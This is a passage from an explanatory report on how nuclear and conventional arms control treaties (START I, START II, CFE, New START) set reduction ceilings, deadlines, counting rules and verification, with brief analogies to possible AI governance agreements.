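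START I cut the number of warheads that each side could launch at short notice, but it did not limit reserve stockpiles or require anyone to destroy the warheads that came off missiles and bombers. Bleek reported in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* that by the end of 2001 the United States had an estimated reserve of more than 5,000 warheads, including short-range ones, and Russia had more than 13,000 in storage.

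### Forty months without a clock

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months after signing START I. It left more than 3,000 long-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. In May 1992, these three states, Russia and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, under which the four former Soviet republics took over the Soviet Union's START I obligations. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and their leaders promised in separate letters to clear their territory of nuclear weapons within START I's seven-year reduction period.

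All five states then had to ratify the treaty. FAS (1995) gives the sequence. The Russian parliament approved it in November 1992, but Russia would not complete ratification until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so any of the three could block the whole schedule. Ukraine's parliament approved START I in November 1993 with conditions that the United States and Russia rejected, then dropped those conditions the following February. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, after receiving security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain, and START I entered into force the same day.

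START I entered into force forty months after it was signed. Because its deadlines ran from entry into force, the delay pushed them all back without changing the intervals between them. The first ceiling took effect in December 1997, more than six years after Bush and Gorbachev agreed to it.

The two sides began exchanging data and inspecting missiles soon after signing, before the treaty took effect. The United States began removing its Minuteman II missiles in July 1992 and destroying their silos in December 1993. When the treaty took effect, the United States was already below all three first-phase ceilings, according to figures in the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). The former Soviet states were below the delivery-vehicle ceiling but still had to cut 588 attributed warheads from their missiles, which was also enough to bring their overall warhead total within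 its limit.

The table shows accountable warheads from the baseline to the final deadline. The 1997 and January 1999 figures come from FAS's *START Treaty* (1997) and *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1999).

| Date | United States | Former Soviet states | Next ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 | No date yet |
| December 1994 | 8,824 | 9,568 | 9,150 in December 1997 |
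| July 1997 | 7,957 | 7,946 | 9,150 in December 1997 |
| January 1999 | 7,958 | 7,362 | 7,950 in December 1999 |
| July 2001 | 7,013 | 5,988 | 6,000 in December 2001 |
| December 2001 | 5,949 | 5,520 (projected) | Final ceiling of 6,000 in force |

The early cuts probably resulted more from the end of the Cold War and the retirement of old missiles than from the interim ceilings. The later ceilings seem to have mattered more, since the United States came down to each one only as its deadline approached. The American warhead count hardly changed between July 1997 and January 1999, when it was eight above the second ceiling. Five months before the final deadline, it was still more than 1,000 above the final ceiling.

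The United States made much of its last cut by removing warheads from missiles and lowering the number attributed to each one. Between July and December 2001, accountable warheads fell by 1,064 while delivery vehicles fell by only 61. Even at ten warheads each, those 61 vehicles would explain no more than 610 of the reduction. Lower attributions must account for most of the rest. According to Nukestrat's *To MIRV or Not to MIRV*, the Air Force announced that year that it had reduced 150 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one, which took 300 off the count.

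Ukraine had sent its last warheads to Russia by 1996, but under START I a missile or bomber still counted for its attributed warheads until its owner eliminated it. In July 1997 Ukraine therefore still had 1,196 accountable warheads. Four years later it had 13 empty missiles, which counted as 130 warheads.

The United States and Russia announced on 5 December 2001 that they had met the final ceilings. Russia also said, in a statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute (2002), that it had questions about how some obligations were being carried out. The ceilings remained binding until the treaty expired in December 2009.

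### START II and the fixed deadline

Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II in January 1993, almost two years before START I took effect. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one warhead, including every SS-18. It would also have counted bombers at their real capacity, removing the largest distortion in the START I figures.

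START II set out two steps, and only the second had a fixed deadline. NTI's *START II* gives the interim ceiling as 3,800 to 4,250 warheads, due seven years after START I entered into force. The final ceiling was due on 1 January 2003. If START I had taken effect in the month that the presidents signed START II, the two deadlines would have been about three years apart. START I took effect later than that, so the interim deadline moved to December 2001, which left only 13 months for the second step.

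The US Senate approved START II in January 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, did not. Its members objected to the cost, among other things. Russia relied heavily on the missiles that the treaty banned and would have had to build several hundred new single-warhead missiles to match the American force. In September 1997 the two governments signed a protocol that moved the interim deadline to the end of 2004 and the final one to the end of 2007, as FAS's *START II Protocol and Letters on Early Deactivation* (1997) sets out. This restored the three-year interval between them. The governments also promised that by the end of 2003 they would deactivate the weapons due for elimination, for example by removing their warheads.

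The protocol solved the timing problem but needed ratification, so the Senate had to vote again. When the Duma finally approved START II in April 2000, it required the Senate to accept both the protocol and a set of 1997 agreements on missile defence before the treaty could take effect. This made the schedule for destroying missiles depend on a separate dispute over missile defence. According to the Arms Control Association, President Clinton had not submitted the 1997 agreements, largely because Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had indicated that the Senate would reject the ones on missile defence.

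The unratified START II treaty may even have slowed cuts that the United States could have made alone. The Senate's 1996 resolution required the president to seek its approval before going below START I's ceilings while START II was not in force. In May 2000 a House committee rejected a proposal to cut to START II levels without waiting for the treaty.

The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The two presidents had already signed another arms treaty, but START I's higher ceilings still applied and allowed Russia to keep 154 of the SS-18s that START II would have eliminated.

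## How the CFE Treaty cut each state's excess weapons by fixed shares

The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty gave each state its own reduction target. Each had to remove a quarter of its excess weapons by the first deadline, 60 percent by the second and the rest by the third. START I could set the same stepped ceilings for both sides because their arsenals were about the same size. But the CFE Treaty's parties ranged from the Soviet Union to Iceland, which has no army, so a common ceiling low enough to bind the smaller states would have disarmed the larger ones.

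### Five categories and two groups

The treaty limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles (such as troop carriers), artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, the weapons an army would need for a large surprise attack. It defined most of them by features an inspector could see or measure. In the treaty text that NTI (1990) reproduces, a tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle, and artillery has a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. States also had to report "look-alikes", which were built on the same chassis as some troop carriers but could not carry an infantry squad, though these vehicles did not count toward the ceilings.

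A weapon counted if it was between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The main exceptions were weapons in production, museum pieces, weapons awaiting export and some vehicles of internal security forces. The holdings in the table come from FAS's *Reduction Years*, a history of the American inspections. NATO's figures include the weapons it acquired when Germany reunified.

| | Ceiling for each group | Most that any one state could hold | NATO, November 1990 | Warsaw Pact, November 1990 |
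|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

The sufficiency rule capped each state's weapons at roughly a third of what both groups together could hold. In practice it restrained only the Soviet Union.

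The treaty also limited where each group could keep its ground weapons. Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed a central zone in which each group could have at most 7,500 tanks in active units. A larger zone, which included the centre as well as France, Britain and the western Soviet Union among others, had a limit of 10,300, and a third zone had a limit of 11,800. Each group could therefore move weapons outwards from the centre but could not concentrate them there. A separate limit of 4,700 applied to the "flanks", which included Norway, part of Turkey and the Soviet military districts in the far north-west and the Caucasus. Each group had to keep any tanks beyond 16,500 in fenced storage sites.

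The members of each group divided its ceilings among themselves and told the other side the result. According to the American government's commentary on the treaty, which FAS keeps online, these national ceilings made it easy to identify the state responsible for a violation. With only a group ceiling, nobody could have said which NATO member had broken the treaty if the alliance exceeded 20,000 tanks. The Soviet Union took 13,150 of its group's 20,000 tanks, and the United States took 4,006 of NATO's. A state could later raise its ceiling, but once its group had allotted the full total, another member had to lower its own by the same amount.

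### From excess to deadlines

The treaty called the number of weapons that a state had to remove its reduction liability:

reduction liability = holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is greater − the state's own ceiling.

Because the formula used the greater figure, a state gained nothing by moving weapons out of Europe between the two dates. Article VIII then set the pace:

| Time after entry into force | What each state had to do |
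|---|---|
| First 120 days | Accept inspections of its declared holdings |
| By month 16 | Remove at least 25 percent of its liability |
| By month 28 | Remove at least 60 percent |
| By month 40 | Remove all of it and be at or below its ceiling |

The shares applied to each category separately, so a state could not make up for a slow start on tanks by scrapping more artillery. The deadlines ran from 17 July 1992, when the parties began to apply the treaty provisionally, rather than from its formal entry into force on 9 November. The three phases therefore ended in November 1993, 1994 and 1995.

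During the first 120 days, inspectors visited declared sites to compare the weapons there with the figures each state had supplied. American teams led 43 such visits, according to FAS. Each state could run only two reduction sites in this period, so that large-scale scrapping did not disturb the count. After that it could run 20 at once, few enough for the other group to inspect them all. A state could not refuse an inspection of its reductions.

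Russia's figures show how the formula worked. They come from Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, and cover only the weapons west of the Urals that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. The phase targets apply the treaty's percentages to Wilcox's totals.

| | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings at signature | 16,589 | 7,719 |
| Holdings in July 1992 | 19,399 | 8,326 |
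| Russia's ceiling | 11,480 | 6,415 |
| Reduction liability | 7,919 | 1,911 |
| To remove by November 1993 | 1,980 | 478 |
| To remove by November 1994 | 4,752 | 1,147 |
| To remove by November 1995 | 7,919 | 1,911 |
| Holdings in November 1995 | 10,372 | 5,680 |

In both categories the July 1992 figure was higher, so it set the liability. For tanks, the figure at signature was higher, at 10,333 compared with 9,338 in July 1992. Russia's tank ceiling was 6,400. Wilcox subtracts this ceiling from the July 1992 figure and gets a liability of 2,938, but the treaty's formula would give 3,933. The choice of date could therefore change the number of tanks Russia had to remove by about 1,000.

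The phases were meant to stop states from leaving their reductions until the end. Like any schedule based on shares of an excess, they did not limit how many weapons a state held in the meantime. A state could even add new tanks, provided that it kept removing old ones on schedule and was below its ceiling at month 40, when all the numerical limits took effect.

This would have let a state cheat by bringing worn-out tanks into Europe and scrapping those instead. The treaty therefore credited a state only for weapons it had declared as present in the area at signature. The parties applied this rule from the day they signed, well before the treaty entered into force.

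### Ways to take a weapon off the count

FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* allowed a state to destroy a weapon by cutting, blowing up, crushing or smashing it, depending on the type. To destroy a tank by cutting, a crew had to sever the gun within 100 millimetres of the breech, disable the breech, cut through one of the gun's mountings, and cut sections out of the hull. Or the crew could drop a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in one. An aircraft had to end up in three pieces or have its fuselage squeezed by at least 30 percent in height, length or width.

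The rules specified what damage had to be done to a weapon but let its owner choose the tools and keep parts such as radios. The weapon still counted until its owner had completed the procedure and notified the other parties.

States could also convert some tanks and armoured vehicles to civilian machines, including bulldozers, fire engines, cranes and icebreaking tractors. Conversion saved some of a vehicle's value but left more of the vehicle intact than destruction did, so the treaty capped the number of conversions. A state could convert tanks equal to 5.7 percent of its tank ceiling, up to 750, and armoured vehicles equal to 15 percent of its armoured vehicle ceiling, up to 3,000. Small states could convert 150 of each. The caps seem to have been set to fit the Soviet Union, since 5.7 percent of its ceiling of 13,150 tanks is almost exactly 750, and 15 percent of its ceiling of 20,000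 armoured vehicles is 3,000.

A state could take partly destroyed armoured vehicles off the count by month 40 and finish converting or destroying them by month 64. States could also put weapons on display or use vehicles as targets on firing ranges. Air forces could use old aircraft to train ground crews, and could shoot down up to 200 as target drones. The treaty also let states convert certain Soviet-built combat trainers into unarmed trainers, and multi-purpose attack helicopters into support helicopters.

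### Transfers between allies

A state with too many weapons could lower its liability by giving some of them to an ally, a practice negotiators called "cascading". If the ally was below its ceiling, it could keep the weapons. If not, its own liability rose, and it had to scrap the same number of its older weapons.

American planning figures that accompany Woolsey's *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, the chief American negotiator's farewell statement, show what this meant. The United States had 5,904 tanks in Europe and a ceiling of 4,006, so its liability was 1,898. It planned to transfer 1,993 tanks, enough to meet the whole liability without destroying one. Turkey was to receive 1,052 tanks from its allies, Greece 804 and Spain 532. Turkey already had 2,823 tanks and a ceiling of 2,795. To take in the new ones it would have had to remove:

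2,823 + 1,052 − 2,795 = 1,080 tanks.

NATO's tank total would therefore still fall, but the tanks scrapped would be Turkey's oldest instead of surplus American ones. Transferring armoured vehicles could avoid destruction altogether. Turkey had 1,502 and was allowed 3,120, so it could keep all 600 that its allies planned to send.

This made the treaty easier for NATO members to accept and gave the poorer ones better equipment. It also meant that an alliance could end up with a smaller but more modern force. The Congressional Budget Office, in a memorandum accompanying Woolsey's statement, added that the United States could meet its obligations from equipment in storage without disbanding any units.

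### The weapons that left before the count

The Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals before it signed the treaty. The two groups of states together had reduction liabilities of 47,579 pieces at signature, so the relocation removed more weapons from the count than the entire reduction schedule would. If the equipment had stayed, most of it would have added to the Soviet liability.

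The treaty did not forbid the Soviet Union from moving weapons east out of the treaty area before signature, because it counted only what was in the area at signature. Some governments still called the move a circumvention, and NATO members worried that the weapons could come back quickly. The move also made the Soviet declaration hard to check. Some NATO officials at first thought the declaration left out as many as 40,000 weapons, because American intelligence had lost track of the equipment heading east. Three months later, American estimates were within 2,000 to 3,000 of the Soviet figures. Owners of AI chips could lower their baseline in the same way if they could ship hardware to a country outside the agreement before the counting date.

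A second dispute concerned weapons that had stayed in Europe. The Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that their equipment, along with that of the naval infantry, was exempt because the treaty did not cover naval forces. It made a similar claim for armoured vehicles used to guard its nuclear missiles. No other party agreed, and NATO held that a tank between the Atlantic and the Urals counted whichever service owned it.

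Wilcox cites a March 1991 letter to Gorbachev in which the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, warned that giving way would add 3,439 weapons to the 19,700 the country already had to destroy. Yazov also feared that it would lead to limits on Soviet naval aircraft but not on the American navy. Another general said that the divisions had begun moving to coastal defence in 1987, long before the treaty. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister who had negotiated the treaty, had resigned in December 1990, and the armed forces now led the talks on the issue. The American government refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the two sides had settled the dispute.

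On 14 June 1991, the Soviet Union made two pledges. The first was legally binding. It limited the naval infantry and coastal defence forces to 933 tanks, 972 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, and required the Soviet Union to remove the same numbers from its other forces. The Soviet Union would make half of these reductions in Europe and half east of the Urals. The 1,701 troop carriers with the missile forces did not increase the number of weapons it had to cut.

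The second pledge was only political. The Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert about a quarter of the weapons it had already moved east, or at least 14,500: 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces. NATO inspectors had no right to visit the sites, so the Soviet Union promised to do the work where satellites could see it.

By January 1996 Russia had destroyed 1,264 of the tanks, 685 of the armoured vehicles and 3,453 of the artillery pieces, or 37 percent of the total. A Russian general blamed a lack of money and suitable facilities, and much of the equipment was by then in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. The promise's weaker legal status and the absence of inspectors may also have made it easier to neglect, though the record does not show how much each cause contributed.

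### Eight heirs to one liability

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, eight new states had territory in the treaty area and no agreement on who owned the weapons. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed out of the treaty, but Soviet equipment on their soil still counted. The eight states met in Tashkent on 15 May 1992 and divided up both the weapons and the Soviet ceilings. Russia received 6,400 of the 13,150 tanks allowed under the Soviet ceiling. The other parties went ahead with ratification on the understanding that the new states' reduction liabilities would add up to the Soviet Union's.

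In December 1992, the states' declared liabilities fell 1,789 tanks short of the original Soviet figure of 7,575, and 819 armoured vehicles short of 9,890. Armenia and Azerbaijan, then at war with each other, declared no liability at all, although both reported more weapons than their ceilings allowed. They wanted credit for equipment lost in combat, which the treaty did not give. Departing Russian troops had also left behind broken vehicles that nobody would claim, and armed groups outside government control held others. By November 1994, the gap in tanks had narrowed to 539, but the gap in armoured vehicles had grown to 1,394.

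The CFE formula worked only if every weapon was assigned to a state, because a weapon that no state claimed dropped out of the reduction schedule. A common ceiling for the former Soviet area would have revealed the excess, but without assigning it to any state.

### What the schedule achieved, and what it cost

*The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports that the parties had made more than 70 percent of all reductions by the end of the second phase in November 1994, when 60 percent were required. It also reports a growing gap between NATO members, which had made 90 percent of their reductions by the end of March 1995, and the eastern states, which had made 70 percent. By the final deadline in November 1995, the parties had removed 47,424 weapons, 95 percent of the total due.

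The next table compares selected states' total holdings in all five categories, using figures from FAS.

| | July 1992 | November 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 42,692 | 25,356 | −41% |
| Germany | 22,300 | 8,599 | −61% |
| Ukraine | 18,341 | 13,950 | −24% |
| United States | 12,846 | 4,718 | −63% |
| Romania | 10,603 | 5,308 | −50% |
| France | 8,219 | 7,080 | −14% |

The treaty did not cause all of these cuts. The United States could have kept 4,006 tanks in Europe but had only 1,254 there in November 1995, because it had sent forces to the Gulf War and then shrunk its army. Russia could not afford the forces it had inherited. The treaty's more certain effect was to make the cuts visible and hard to reverse. Its parties had carried out 2,351 inspections by the end of the third phase, and Wallner reports few serious access problems or signs of violations outside the Caucasus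 war zones.

Destroying a tank by the prescribed methods was expensive, and the burden was heaviest for states with little money. Germany, which had inherited East Germany's arsenal, finished early, in May 1995, at an estimated cost of more than 100 million marks. It had avoided much of the destruction by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. Belarus stopped work in February 1995, citing its economy, and said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them. NATO governments protested, without effect. Belarus resumed in October, after Germany had promised support and the first technical assistance had arrived, but this was too late to meet the deadline.

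Other states used the exemption for exports. If a government declared that a weapon was awaiting export, the weapon no longer counted, so the state's reduction liability fell. These exports reduced the number of tanks in Europe but might have increased it in some other region.

When Russia complained about the cost, the parties relaxed the rules for the equipment east of the Urals. In 1996 they gave Russia until 2000 to finish and agreed that, under certain conditions, it could leave vehicles outdoors with their hoods up until they had rusted beyond use.

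### The dispute over the flanks

By November 1995 Russia had made the cuts the treaty required of it in Europe, at least if the Black Sea Fleet's equipment is not counted. It was still in breach because of where it kept its remaining weapons.

The negotiators drew the flank zone for the Soviet Union. After 1991, the zone covered more than half of Russia's European territory, and Russia could keep no more than 20 percent of the weapons the treaty limited, and only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units, there. The zone included the North Caucasus, where Russia went to war in Chechnya at the end of 1994. Russia wanted the limits lifted, but Turkey, which borders the region, resisted, and Finland and the Baltic states also had reservations about moving the zone's boundaries.

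The day after the deadline, all 30 parties declared that they would solve the problem by shrinking the zone. They agreed on the details in May 1996. Until May 1999, Russia could keep 4,397 armoured combat vehicles in the smaller zone, roughly what it already had there, and 3,700 after that. In exchange, it had to report its holdings there every six months and accept ten more inspections a year in the areas removed from the zone.

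### Suspension and withdrawal

The treaty still divided Europe into two groups, although one of them no longer existed and several of its former members were about to join the other. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted version that replaced the group limits with national and territorial ones, but it never took effect. Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that Russia ratified it, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova.

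In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty, and on 12 December it stopped accepting inspections and supplying the required data. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice if its supreme interests were at risk. The United States, Turkey and Canada objected that it had no clause on suspension, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official record of the parties' notices. NATO members kept applying the treaty to Russia for four years, then stopped giving Russia data in 2011 while continuing to deal with the other parties.

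Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, more than a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and left on 7 November. It cited NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the adapted treaty. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary. Some states outside NATO suspended it later, most recently Kazakhstan in December 2025. Several NATO members called their suspension reversible, but Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE* considers reversal largely theoretical because it depends on Russia's return or an end to the war.

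The treaty's definitions and procedures may outlast its limits. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, suggests that a ceasefire in Ukraine could use them in a "mini-CFE" that would restrict heavy weapons in particular areas and provide for inspections. In the Balkans, an arms control agreement under the 1995 Dayton peace accords already borrowed the treaty's five weapons categories and led to the destruction of 6,580 heavy weapons. Simonet adds that negotiators would have to update the categories to include drones, which the 1990 treaty did not cover and which have had a large effect on the war.

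## How New START set one deadline and no interim ceilings

START I and the CFE Treaty each set two interim reduction targets before the final deadline. New START, which the United States and Russia signed on 8 April 2010, set none and gave both sides seven years to get below three ceilings. Both met the deadline, although Russia was above one ceiling partway through and disputed how the United States had got below another.

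### Three limits and one date

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* sets the limits. They applied from 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force.

| What counted | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
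| Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or non-deployed | 800 |

A missile counted as deployed if it was in a working launcher, such as a silo or a tube on an operational submarine. A launcher counted as non-deployed if it held no missile or was used for tests or training.

New START dropped START I's separate limits on heavy missiles, mobile missiles and throw-weight, and let each side decide how to divide its force between land, sea and air.

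The Moscow Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2002, had also set a single deadline. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. It did not define a deployed warhead, so the United States included bomber weapons stored near their aircraft and Russia counted no bomber weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Each side had to report its total only once, on the last day, and New START replaced the treaty before then. New START also set a single deadline but added definitions, inspections and an exchange of data every six months.

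### Why the two sides could do without interim steps

New START required much smaller cuts than START I, so neither side could fall far behind by cutting first. START I had required the United States to remove more than 4,500 attributed warheads, or 43 percent of its total. When New START took effect in February 2011, the United States had 1,800 warheads under the new rules and had to remove 250 of them, or 14 percent. It also had to remove 182 deployed missiles and bombers, and 324 launchers and bombers overall. Russia was already below two of the three ceilings and had to remove only 65 launchers or bombers.

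The two countries also knew each other's forces well by 2010. They had been inspecting each other's missiles since 1988, when the INF Treaty took effect. Under START I, the United States had tracked Russia's mobile missiles as they entered and left service for 15 years. Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with the dozens the Soviet Union had built each year in the 1980s, so it would have needed a long time to build a hidden stock.

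Both governments wanted freedom to plan as well. The American navy intended to start disabling submarine launch tubes in 2015, and the air force expected to finish filling old silos with gravel by 2017. With interim ceilings, the treaty would have dictated the order of such work. The Congressional Research Service says the limits were simpler because the United States wanted flexibility and fears of a surprise attack had weakened. The same reasons probably explain the single deadline.

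The lack of interim ceilings also created a risk. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice, and could have done so in 2017 without having removed any warheads.

### Holdings on the way to 2018

The figures below are the two governments' own declarations. The 2011 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. The figures for the next three dates come from the 2012, 2013 and 2015 editions of the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The Arms Control Association reported the 2018 figures.

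| Date | US warheads | Russian warheads | US deployed missiles and bombers | Russian deployed missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 882 | 521 |
| March 2012 | 1,737 | 1,492 | 812 | 494 |
| March 2013 | 1,654 | 1,480 | 792 | 492 |
| September 2014 | 1,642 | 1,643 | 794 | 528 |
| February 2018 | 1,350 | 1,444 | 652 | 527 |
| Ceiling from February 2018 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 700 | 700 |

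Russia began below the final warhead limit and fell further, but then added 163 warheads between March 2013 and September 2014. That put it 93 above the limit, which was legal because the limit did not yet apply. Its deployed missiles and bombers rose by 36 over the same period, probably because new multiple-warhead missiles were entering service faster than old ones were leaving.

Critics of the treaty argued in 2010 that Russia would reduce its forces with or without an agreement, and the first data seemed to support them. Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* noted that Russia was under the warhead ceiling seven years early. But Russia's total later rose above the ceiling, which counts against the critics because Russia then had to reduce it again by 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* reports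 that Russia put fewer warheads on some of its missiles to meet the limit.

The United States made most of its cuts in the second half of the seven years. It removed 88 deployed missiles and bombers from the count by September 2014, about halfway through, and 142 after that. It also cut its total of launchers and bombers from 1,124 to exactly 800, while Russia cut its total from 865 to 779.

Interim ceilings would have made little difference to either side. Ceilings halfway between the American starting figures and the final limits would have been 1,675 warheads and 791 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2014, both countries would have met the warhead ceiling, and the United States would have exceeded the missile and bomber ceiling by three.

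### Declared warheads instead of attributed ones

New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, whereas START I assigned a fixed number to each missile type. Under New START, two missiles of the same type could have different counts, and the owner could change a missile's count while the treaty was in force.

Each side declared its total, and the other could make spot checks ten times a year at bases with deployed weapons. At the start of a visit, the hosts handed over a list of how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts had to let them confirm its warhead count. At a bomber base, they could pick three aircraft. Every missile and bomber also had a serial number in a shared database, which inspectors could compare with the number on the weapon.

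The inspectors never saw most of the force, but a cheat could not know which missile they would choose. Suppose a country with 500 missiles secretly put extra warheads on 50 of them, and inspectors used all ten visits to check missiles. If each choice were a random draw from the whole force, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

Over two years, the chance would be 88 percent. With only five overloaded missiles, it would be about 10 percent a year, but five missiles would add few warheads. The actual odds would depend on which bases the inspectors visited.

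The negotiators still used a fixed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead whether it carried bombs or cruise missiles. They did this because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors counting the actual weapons would usually have found none.

The next table shows the effect of the change by comparing the two treaties' counts for the invented force used to illustrate START I.

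| Part of the force | Real weapons | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ICBMs with three warheads each | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 50 ICBMs of the same type with one warhead each | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 20 empty silos for the same type | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 submarine missiles with eight warheads each | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 30 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 600 | 300 | 30 |
| 40 bombers with 16 bombs each | 640 | 40 | 40 |
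| Total | 1,840 | 1,100 | 670 |

New START counts the missiles' 600 warheads exactly, while START I counts them as 760. New START is less accurate on bombers, counting 1,240 weapons as 70. The total is 39 percent lower under New START than under START I, although no weapons have been removed. The comparison in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, which puts the 1,550 ceiling 74 percent below START I's 6,000, therefore overstates the reduction in real weapons.

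Some of the American count under START I had been equally fictional. The navy had converted four missile submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but had left their launch tubes in place. Each therefore still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads, which made:

4 × 24 × 8 = 768 warheads.

Under New START, the four submarines no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. In return, the United States had to show Russian inspectors that the submarines' tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles, and Russia could return to check them up to six times.

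### Empty launchers and stored warheads

If the treaty had limited only deployed missiles and bombers, a country could have removed the missiles from 200 silos, kept the silos in working order, and reloaded them in a crisis. The empty silos would not have counted toward the limit.

The ceiling of 800 closed most of this gap. A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have at most 100 more launchers or bombers in any condition. That left some room for repairs, tests and training, but not for a second force.

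In February 2018, the United States had 148 non-deployed launchers and bombers, and Russia had 252. The United States could lawfully have deployed 48 more missiles or bombers before reaching the limit of 700, and Russia could have deployed 173 more.

The treaty set no limit on missiles in storage. Each country had to keep them at listed sites, such as factories, repair shops and test ranges, and could take no more than 30 days to move one between sites. The permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended, and Russia instead had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant. These rules made it risky to keep a secret stock, and the launcher ceiling limited how many of those missiles a country could quickly make ready to fire.

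New START had no such rules for warheads in storage. A warhead stopped counting once its owner took it off a deployed missile, and the owner could keep it. The treaty also dropped START I's restrictions on removing some of a missile's warheads while keeping the missile deployed. The owner of the invented force could meet a ceiling of 600 by moving 70 warheads into storage.

It could also put them back, since the 50 ICBMs with one warhead each have room for 100 more. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had left stored warheads out of the talks from the start. Including them would have meant inspecting storage bunkers, which neither START treaty provided for. A treaty on AI would have a similar gap if it covered only the models that companies release and not those they keep for internal use.

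### The dispute over converted weapons

A launcher or bomber counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner had eliminated or converted it. New START's procedures for doing so were cheaper than START I's and did less damage.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Dig it out to 8 metres or blow it up to 6 metres | The same, or fill it with rubble, earth or gravel, or use a method of the owner's choice |
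| Truck launcher | Remove the launch equipment, cut it up and shorten the truck | Remove the launch equipment, and repaint the truck if it stays in use at a declared site |
| Submarine tubes | Cut the missile section out of the submarine | Remove the hatches, their outer coverings and any gas generators, which push the missile out |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail and wings, and cut the body in two | Cut off the tail or a wing, or cut the body in two |

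A country could also convert a bomber so that it could not use nuclear weapons, or convert individual tubes on a submarine still in service so that they could not launch missiles. The United States relied on such conversions. It disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all, reportedly by removing the gas generators and bolting the covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

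On the day of the deadline, the Russian foreign ministry said that the United States had met the limits partly through conversions that Russia could not confirm, as TASS reported. In October, the ministry said it could not verify that the United States had reached the treaty's levels at all (TASS, 2018). Russia also complained about a few training silos that the United States did not count.

Russia and the United States disagreed over whether a conversion had to be permanent. Russia objected that the United States could undo its conversions. The United States answered that the treaty did not require permanence and that Russia could inspect the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. Both positions had some support in the text. Under the treaty's protocol, the owner chose the method, and the other side could ask for a demonstration but could not reject the result. But the protocol also required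 that the other side be able to confirm the conversion, a requirement that means little if its doubts have no effect.

The dispute affected compliance with only one of the three ceilings. Counting the 97 disputed items would have given the United States 897 launchers and bombers, well above the limit of 800. The other two totals would have stayed within their limits. The disputed tubes were empty, so they added no deployed missiles or warheads. Even if all 41 bombers had counted as deployed, the United States would have had 693 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,391 warheads.

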